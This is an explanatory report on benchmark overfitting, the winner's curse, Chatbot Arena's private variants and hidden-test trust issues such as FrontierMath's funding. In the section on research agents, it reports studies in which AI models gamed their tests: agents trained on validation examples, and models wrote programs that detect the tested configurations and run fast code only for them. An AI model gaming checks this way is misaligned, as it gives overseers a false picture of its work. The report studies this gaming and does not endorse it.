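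| Benchmark | Score gap, overall records | Score gap, task scores | False wins, overall records | False wins, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The final submission never ranked first on the held-out questions, so all of its first places were false. The contrast was greatest on HELM Lite, where the attacker gained almost nothing from overall records but reached first place nearly every time using task scores.

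Nobody makes 32,768 submissions to a closed test with a monthly limit, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their results are more worrying for leaderboards with loose limits and for internal tests that a developer's engineers run all day.

They also propose a fix called the Frontier Ladder. The organiser releases a submission's task scores, with noise, only if the submission beats all earlier ones by some margin under at least one weighting of the tasks. When they added a half-point margin, without noise, to the HELM Capabilities experiment, false wins fell to 67% with task scores and 8% with overall records. Larger margins lowered these rates further but hid real improvements. The alternative is to support fewer comparisons, which would disadvantage a hospital that cares about drug interactions rather than the overall average.

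### Correcting a winner's score

The best of the 100 random lists scored 54% before the developer had used any feedback. Statisticians call this inflation of the top score the winner's curse, and it also occurs when a developer searches for the best prompt.

The simplest correction is to choose the winner on half of the questions and score it on the other half, but the result then depends a lot on which questions land in which half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SIREN that averages over many splits. After finishing its search, the developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of questions not used in the search, which it splits randomly in half ten times. In each split, it uses one half to weight the prompts, giving more weight to those that score better, and the other half to compute the weighted average score.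 The reported figure is the mean over the ten splits, with an error margin that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with reporting the winner's score, using eleven open-weight models on the maths and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

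This comparison makes the winner's curse look larger than it was. The reference is the expected score under SIREN's weighting rule, which, at the setting used, gives good prompts only slightly more weight than bad ones. If two prompts score 30% and 40%, their weights are 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a developer who deploys the best prompt should expect a higher score.

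Another of their baselines gives a better estimate of the bias. It also uses repeated splits, but picks a single winner on one half and scores it on the other. Its averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the uncorrected ones in all four combinations of subject and search method. So picking a winner probably inflated scores by a little under one point, enough to change the order of two close models. Removing this bias requires questions that the search never used, which for a hidden test means leaving some out of the leaderboard scores.

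## Does overfitting to leaderboards happen in practice?

An attacker who submits random answers can gain ten points on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions within 101 submissions, but ordinary developers submit systems they expect to work. To measure how much those developers overfit, researchers need a second set of questions on which no one has received feedback. Two studies from 2019 each had such a set, and both found much less overfitting than the theory allows. Both studies are dated, since they cover contest entries and image classifiers from before large language models dominated the leaderboards.

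### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, splits each hidden test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples belong to which part. They see their public score straight away, but their private score only when the contest ends. If a contestant has fitted a system to chance patterns in the public part, the private score should be lower than the public one.

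Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of them, a line fitted through all the submissions stayed close to the diagonal where the two scores are equal. The
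organisers of the remaining contest confirmed that they had not split the data purely at random.

The best submissions have usually had the most tuning, so the researchers also checked the top 10% separately. In two of the four most popular contests, these submissions showed little sign of a gap between public and private accuracy. In one of the other two, public accuracy was about one percentage point higher than private accuracy, and in the other it was lower by a similar amount.

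A stricter statistical test did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In most of these contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common in the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, which had received no feedback. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But some of these contests had hundreds of thousands of test examples, so even a gap of a fraction of a point could be detected.

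Five of the 34 contests had noticeably larger average gaps. One was the contest with the faulty split, and another took about 4,000 examples from the brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. HumanEval has 164 and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500.

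Kaggle's contestants also knew that the private score would decide the winner, so they had a reason not to overfit to the public one. A developer who wants first place on a permanent leaderboard doesn't have that reason. The Kaggle results are therefore better evidence for keeping a private test set for final scoring than for letting people reuse a test without such a set.

Some contestants have tuned their entries to the public leaderboard. In a contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests and compares their scores with the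 private leaderboards because of such overfitting.

A fall in rank alone is weaker evidence of overfitting. On *MS MARCO* (2021), a text-search leaderboard, the system that came first on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, but a few unlucky queries could explain that drop.

### New tests for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image-recognition test with ten categories, had no unused private test data that researchers could open, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they recreated the validation set, whose labels are public, because most researchers had been developing and testing their models on it.

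Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drop has three possible parts:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - A) + (A - A') + (A' - A_{\text{new}})$$

Here $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the two measured scores, $A$ is the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of images like the old ones, and $A'$ is the same for images like the new ones. The first bracket includes adaptive overfitting, the second is a change in difficulty, and the third is sampling error, which was only about one point.

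The researchers separated the first two by comparing models. Later models had more years of tuning behind them, so if overfitting caused the drop, they should have lost more than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 they lost less:

$$A_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,A_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$

with both scores in percent. A model that scored 90% on the old test would lose about 11 points, and one that scored 98% would lose about 5. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. The order of the models barely changed either. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new test.

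The CIFAR-10 slope is less impressive than it looks, because even a large relative rise in errors lowers a score near 100% by only a few points. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The stable ranking of the models is better evidence that the progress was real. Harder images also seem to account for most of the drop, since scores returned almost to their old level when the researchers used only the easiest of the new ImageNet images. The Kaggle study supports this reading, because a random split removes any systematic difference in difficulty, and the large drops disappear.

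### Why reuse did so little harm

Bertran and colleagues review several explanations, including that models tend to make the same mistakes. If exactly one of two models is right on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. Two models that each score 80% on 1,000 questions and make unrelated mistakes will differ on about 32% of the questions, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If they differ on only 5%, the standard error is 0.7 points. A developer's hundred versions usually miss many of the same questions, so the best of them can't get far ahead of the rest by luck.

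Having many possible answers also helps protect a test. As with the pharmacists' short-answer questions, an attacker gains almost nothing from guessing randomly among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and each wrong guess rules out only one. Researchers may also use feedback less efficiently than an attacker would, for example by staying close to the system they started with.

Another explanation is that the test influences the finished system only through a small number of choices. Suppose a developer picks a system by making 20 yes-or-no choices from a menu that existed before the test. Whatever scores the developer sees along the way, it can only end up with one of about a million systems. The bound for systems fixed in advance applies to that list. On 1,000 questions, this bound is about 9 points, compared with 59 points for a developer who can respond freely to 100 scores. With 10,000 questions,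 the 9-point bound falls to 3 points.

Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers could do anything they liked with the training set, then competed for the highest rank on the test set. Hardt argues that this system's main scientific product is the ranking, rather than the scores. The retests fit his account. A score of 93% on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted accuracy on new images, but a model that beat another on the old test usually beat it on the new one too.

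*Position* (2025), which opposes testing AI with exams made for humans, accepts that benchmarks rank models reliably when the models trained on the same data. But developers of language models choose their own training data. The ranking stays the same if every model's score is two points too high, but it can change if leaked questions or practice material raise only one developer's score. The 2019 results provide little evidence about this uneven inflation.

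### When everyone tunes on the test, and when one developer does

The organisers of ImageNet and GLUE withhold their test labels, so many researchers use the public validation sets both to tune their models and to report their results. The validation sets then serve as open tests.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. They used five small benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a simplified digit-recognition test called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from GLUE (CoLA, MRPC and RTE). On each benchmark they tested eight kinds of model, running 30 rounds per kind with a new split of the data into training, validation and test sets each time. In every round they trained 30 versions with random hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They then compared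 the test score of the version that did best on validation with that of the version that did best on the test.

| Benchmark | Average inflation, in points | Models that move up if only they tune on the test | Models that move up if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
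| RTE | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When every model was tuned on the test, only two of the 40 moved up, each past a model that was practically tied with it. The top model stayed first on all five benchmarks. When one model was tuned on the test and the others weren't, 18 of the 40 would have moved up at least one place. CIFAR-10 adds little to this result because its eight models' scores were too far apart for their ranks to change easily.

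The inflation was usually smaller than the variation between rounds, but it could still push an honest developer's model down the leaderboard. The experiment also leaves out most of what worries theorists, because random search doesn't react to earlier scores. The inflation comes from picking the luckiest of 30 versions. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who designs each version after seeing the last one's score could overfit more.

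### Research agents that react to every score

AI research agents do react to earlier scores. In the main experiment by Bertran and colleagues, a Claude-based agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, seeing only the model's validation score. Another Claude agent then summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, covering details such as the architecture and batch size. A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but not the validation set. If the first agent's success had depended on quirks of the validation set, the fresh agent should have done worse.

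The fresh agent matched, beat or came within 5% of the first agent's result at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record. Without a note, it only matched the first agent's first attempt. In one run that trained a small language model, a 16-token note still worked, but an 8-token note, which had no room for several important settings, failed.

This supports the idea that good methods have short descriptions, but a 5% allowance is too coarse to detect mild overfitting. A model with 90% accuracy could lose 4.5 points and still count as reproduced, and the gaps in the Kaggle contests were usually under one point. The formal guarantee is even looser. With 5,000 validation examples and a 50,000-token vocabulary, the bound for a 32-token note is about 19 points. The direct comparison with fresh examples is more reassuring, because the gap was at most 1.9 points on the classification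 tasks under one-bit feedback.

The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. New agents given 128-token notes could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. The method can therefore expose gross cheating. But the original agents had the validation answers, so this is closer to leakage than to adaptive overfitting.

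Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, got a less comforting result without giving the models any such encouragement. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to write small, fast programs for a graphics chip. Each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model proposed a new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored better on a few fixed configurations, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then ran the final program on a configuration the search had not used.

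Fifty-three programs ended up at least 5% faster than their starting point on the tested configurations. On the new configuration, 16 of them (30%) lost that advantage or gave wrong results. Gallego traced nine of the 16 failures to programs that treated the tested configurations differently from others, usually by checking which configuration they were running and using the fast code only for the tested ones. Compared with the original, one program by Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast on the tested configurations but 10% slower on the new one.

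The 30% includes two harmless cases in which the chip was already close to its maximum speed. It leaves out four programs that passed because the models had written special code for the new configuration, which the task descriptions had revealed by mistake. Removing the two cases and adding the four gives 18 of 53, or 34%. When Gallego deleted the revealing details and repeated the searches, the special code that had depended on them disappeared.

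The two studies differ mainly in how much information the test revealed. Most of the validation sets that Bertran and colleagues used had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the agent got back one number. Gallego's searches typically used about three configurations and reported the speed on each, and the program could read which configuration it was running. Gallego calculates that with only three configurations, even one bit of feedback per round makes the possible error after ten rounds larger than the whole range of the score.

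Gallego's test was also harder because it changed the input size or the kind of arithmetic rather than drawing a fresh sample from the same population. Some of the failures therefore reflect a mismatch between the test and the claim, not adaptive overfitting. All the results come from one chip, with a single search for each combination of task and model. Still, a company that lets an agent optimise its software against a handful of internal tests is much closer to Gallego's situation than to a Kaggle contestant's.

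### Baidu's extra accounts

In 2015, the organisers of the ImageNet competition announced that a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu had broken the limit of two submissions a week. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the rules allowed about 50. The organisers barred the team from submitting for a year.

The team had reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.82% for Google. On a test of 100,000 images, the standard error of such a result is about 0.07 points. If the 200 submissions had been equally good systems that made independent errors, the best would have scored about 0.18 points better than their average, which is most of the team's lead over Google. Real systems share many of their mistakes, so luck probably contributed less. When the leaders are a quarter of a point apart, even the small amounts of overfitting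 found in the Kaggle contests can change which team ranks first.

### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, the organisers let developers try many versions of a model. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by the results.

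The organisers turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Leaderboards based on head-to-head votes assign models the strengths that best fit the votes, then convert them to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Two models can get comparable scores without meeting. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C two times out of three, A's strength is four times C's, so A should beat C 80% of the time.

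In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million comparisons between models and argued that the Arena's rules had let some developers overfit to it. The Arena had seemed hard to overfit because visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no answer key to leak. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

#### Private variants

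Some developers could test several unreleased variants of a model at once and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

How much this raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

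Part of the disagreement is about which gains to count. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly six points, so the highest score among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's estimate. If voters like some variants more than others, the developer also gains by finding the most popular one, and new votes won't remove that gain. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But a developer with only one variant can't gain this way, and the variant that Arena visitors prefer may not be the best one for other users.

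The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected, correctly, that the difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who can withdraw the lower score can still benefit from chance by publishing only the higher one. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

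#### Unequal data

Developers that serve their own models through an API receive every prompt that Arena visitors send to those models. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. The Arena also showed some models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from the small company Reka took part in at most 3.3%. Overall, Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

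LMArena put the share for open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Old prompts are useful because some of them are submitted again. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To find out how much a developer could gain from Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, using GPT-4o to judge the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena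 data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

LMArena correctly points out that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena. ArenaHard's rankings had closely matched the Arena's, but that needn't hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data may also have had too few ordinary chat examples, and a large developer with plenty of its own would probably gain less from Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data improves performance on Arena-style prompts, but it only weakly indicates how much a model's leaderboard score would rise.

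#### Retired models and new rules

The Arena had effectively retired 205 of its 243 public models by almost never showing them, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in 2023 to nearly 50% in early 2025, so a model that was strong in Russian but retired early would have too low a score. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

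Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three per developer at a time. LMArena agreed to neither. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It planned to state this explicitly in a future version, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made it clear to everyone.

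LMArena also announced plans to mark retired models, and to label a new model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes correct for luck, much as a final test set does, if the organisers score them separately from the votes used to pick the winner. But a developer that tested ten variants would avoid the label, and one that tested 27 could still release the variant Arena visitors liked best.

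## Why should anyone believe a score on a test they cannot see?

Singh and colleagues could dispute Chatbot Arena's rankings because they had records of two million comparisons. People who read a score on a closed test usually have no such records. If the pharmacists announce that a chatbot scored 80% on their hidden questions, readers have to trust that the questions are sound, that no developer saw them in advance, that the pharmacists ran every chatbot the same way, and that they didn't leave out results somebody disliked.

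### What readers take on trust

Errors in hidden questions can go uncorrected for a long time. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the test, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that scores rose but the rankings broadly held. The errors therefore probably distorted claims about how good the models were more than claims about which was best.

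Publishing a test problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will quickly fix an error in it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch corrected an error in one of the few public sample problems almost a year after publishing the problem.

Treating every model equally is also difficult. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro on 290 private problems, the connection to Google's servers kept failing on ten of them. Epoch retried each one at least ten times, then marked it wrong. Gemini scored 38%, and would have scored about 39% if it had done as well on those ten as on the rest. Grok 4 had similar failures on 8 of the 48 hardest problems, but Epoch scored those without retrying them because it was short of time. Readers know about these decisions only because Epoch disclosed them.

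Omitted results are even harder to detect. Grok's developer, xAI, paid Epoch for that evaluation. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result. Readers can't confirm the second claim, because they can't distinguish an unpublished result from a test that Epoch never ran.

### Questions sent over an API

A developer can log the questions that evaluators send over an API, even if they are encrypted in transit, because its servers normally have to decrypt them before the model can answer. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls the result "indirect data leaking". It reviewed published research to work out how much test data researchers had sent to OpenAI's models under terms that let the company train on it. The review shows how much data OpenAI could have used, but doesn't establish that it used any.

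Evaluators can avoid the developer's servers if the model's weights are public. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks, another company's hosting service, for data security. Fireworks still received the questions, but it presumably had less reason to want them than DeepSeek did. The service failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

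Evaluators of closed models can ask for a no-logging contract, often called zero data retention, under which the developer agrees not to store the questions. This is stronger than a promise not to train on the questions, which would leave them on file for staff to read. A developer that broke the contract would risk a lawsuit, and an employee might expose the breach.

But the evaluator can't inspect the servers to confirm that they kept nothing, and the terms may allow exceptions, such as records the law requires. The contract doesn't cover questions sent earlier on ordinary terms. It also doesn't prove which model answered, so a developer that recognised the pharmacists' account could give them a better version than the public gets. Special hardware and cryptography can replace some of these promises with checks.

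### FrontierMath and OpenAI

OpenAI owned the FrontierMath questions, so it could see them without needing logs. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

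Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by one of Epoch's contractors, says they had signed confidentiality agreements and that Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or put them in online editors. Epoch's contract stopped it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark on 7 November 2024, but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on 20 December.

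OpenAI said that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while other models had solved less than 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't yet disclose who owned the problems or who could see them.

The contractor's post drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them. He also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing it.

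In its formal clarification, Epoch then described the holdout as 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, which it had not done consistently.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when the magazine published Meyer (2025), *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, on how OpenAI presented o3's results.

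Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Its benchmark page now discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has also built a test whose answers no sponsor could have seen in advance, because nobody had them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test's 68 mathematical questions, which were still open in August 2026 and are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

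### Did OpenAI misuse its access?

Epoch has confirmed the access. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without a test on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a lower score than OpenAI had claimed. Differences in testing could explain the gap without any cheating. OpenAI had used a version with more computing power, and it may also have used a better harness. Its score may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

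Glazer also points out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. If the model had memorised the answers, both scores should have been high, since recalling an answer takes little computing. Extra computing or tools therefore explain the gap better than memorisation does.

A developer with access to the hidden problems can benefit without training on them. It can test every experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score, which is adaptive overfitting with no limit on submissions. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggests that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a second model that grades reasoning steps, which could then help train other models. A developer could also buy thousands of similar problems and train on those.

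Besiroglu described the verbal agreement as covering only training. McAleese's denial is broader, but outsiders can't check it. One commenter on the contractor's post found the denial plausible because OpenAI had so little time between receiving the problems and announcing o3.

The holdout set would catch only a large effect. Suppose a model scores about 25% on both the 50 holdout problems and the other 250. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of

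$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250}} \approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 points. Access would have to raise the score on the 250 problems by about 13 points before Epoch could be reasonably confident that the gap wasn't chance, and even then the holdout problems might simply be harder.

### When the examiner sells training data

Scale AI sells training data to developers, and in May 2024 began ranking their models. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company described itself as a neutral third party with private datasets that "can't be gamed". The first leaderboards covered coding, instruction following, maths and Spanish, with about 1,000 examples in each dataset. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, on every leaderboard except maths, human annotators compared two models' answers to the same prompts and judged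 which was better and by how much.

Scale's main safeguard limits the exposure of prompts through APIs. By default, a model can join a leaderboard only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts. In exceptional cases, such as a major launch, Scale may add a later model, but it greys out the entry and notes the risk of overfitting. Each set of prompts therefore gives each developer only one round of testing without that risk, so Scale needs new prompts for every generation of models. The company planned to refresh the leaderboards several times a year. It also vetted its annotators, published details of its methods and planned to have outside organisations review its work.

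*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) argues that a company that runs hidden tests and also sells training data to model developers has a conflict of interest, even if no question leaks. It has a reason to design tests that suit its customers' models. Annotators who write training examples and later judge the models may also, without meaning to, prefer answers from a model that has learned their style.

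To measure this second effect, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the annotators at two data companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, gave both copies 805 new prompts, and asked GPT-4o and Claude to choose the better response to each.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
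|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On an Elo scale, GPT-4o's votes put the first copy 7 points ahead, while Claude's put it 81 points behind.

The two judges clearly disagree, but the experiment doesn't show which of them is biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, because every vote that one copy loses goes to the other. Perhaps the second copy was better and GPT-4o favoured the one it had trained, or the copies were equally good and Claude was biased.

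Human annotators probably have more varied tastes than a single AI model, so the effect at a real company could be smaller. It also shouldn't arise in a maths test with definite answers. Bansal and Maini say that they don't see it in SEAL's actual rankings. (Maini is affiliated with DatologyAI, another company that works on training data, and so has a possible conflict of interest too.)

Scale's conflict became more obvious in June 2025, when Meta, whose models compete with others that Scale ranks, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (2025), Lennon and Levinson wrote that Scale remained independent and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Scale's interim chief executive said that Meta had no preferential access to anything, according to Bloomberg's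 *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). OpenAI had begun ending its work with Scale before the deal and continued to do so afterward, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

These assurances cover confidential information, but the bias that Bansal and Maini describe can arise without it. They recommend that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and that different organisations do the training and the testing. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026), however, describes how Scale expanded SEAL's work into a unit that studies both evaluation and post-training. Researching training methods isn't the same as selling data to a client, but it does bring the evaluator closer to the developers it evaluates.

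### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues think organisers can earn trust by publishing a test's design while keeping its content private. They add that keeping the content private takes ongoing work, so organisers should refresh their questions and limit how often models are exposed to them.

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) do something close to this with a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. They hide the live questions but publish samples, and explain how linguists wrote and cross-checked the sentences. For translation, they use AI judges from three companies, measure how much the judges favour their own companies' models, and compare the judges' marks with those of professional annotators. Readers can criticise all of this without seeing a live question.

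Content and design are sometimes hard to separate. Truong and colleagues count the grading rules and the method of combining scores as content, but they also list scoring criteria among the things organisers should publish. The pharmacists, for example, might give more weight to fatal drug interactions than to minor ones. If they hide the weights, developers can't exploit them, but a hospital won't know what a score of 80% means.

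NIST's face recognition evaluations are a successful example of testing with private content. Companies submit their algorithms and NIST runs them itself, so it doesn't have to send the test images to a company's servers. It often keeps the images secret even after the evaluation ends. NIST publishes detailed reports that include how often the algorithms match photos of different people or fail to match photos of the same person, and how accuracy differs between demographic groups.

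But Truong and colleagues rate NIST's design as only moderately open, because outsiders can see little of the specific tasks. They say much of NIST's credibility comes from being a government body with no commercial stake in the results. This case is therefore better evidence for having an independent examiner than for publishing the design.

The SAT is a better example of public design. The College Board's studies follow students' grades over four years of college, and outside experts review the test. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because developers may be able to see test questions in their API logs, and a student can't commission the questions and receive the answers, as OpenAI did. Developers may also replace a model long before anyone has four years of evidence about its performance. Evaluators could check whether scores predicted how useful earlier models were, but they would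 have to assume the relationship still holds for new ones.

### Does uncertainty discourage gaming?

Secrecy might also change how developers train their models. Suppose pharmacists are evaluating a chatbot that needs four equally important skills: spotting drug interactions, calculating doses, recognising side effects and checking for allergies. They know how to test only the first two. If they reveal this, a developer that cares only about its score will train for those two. If they instead say that they will test one skill, chosen at random from a secret list, and the developer thinks all four are equally likely to be tested, its best plan is to train for all four. The chatbot then also improves at the skills the pharmacists couldn't have tested.

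Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, turn this idea into a theorem. When the evaluator tests one randomly chosen task from a hidden collection,

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot TV(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

Here the loss is how far the developer's model falls short of the best possible one, with each task weighted by its importance to society. $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, $\mu$ is the set of importance weights, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to be on the test. $TV$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between $\mu$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ across all tasks.

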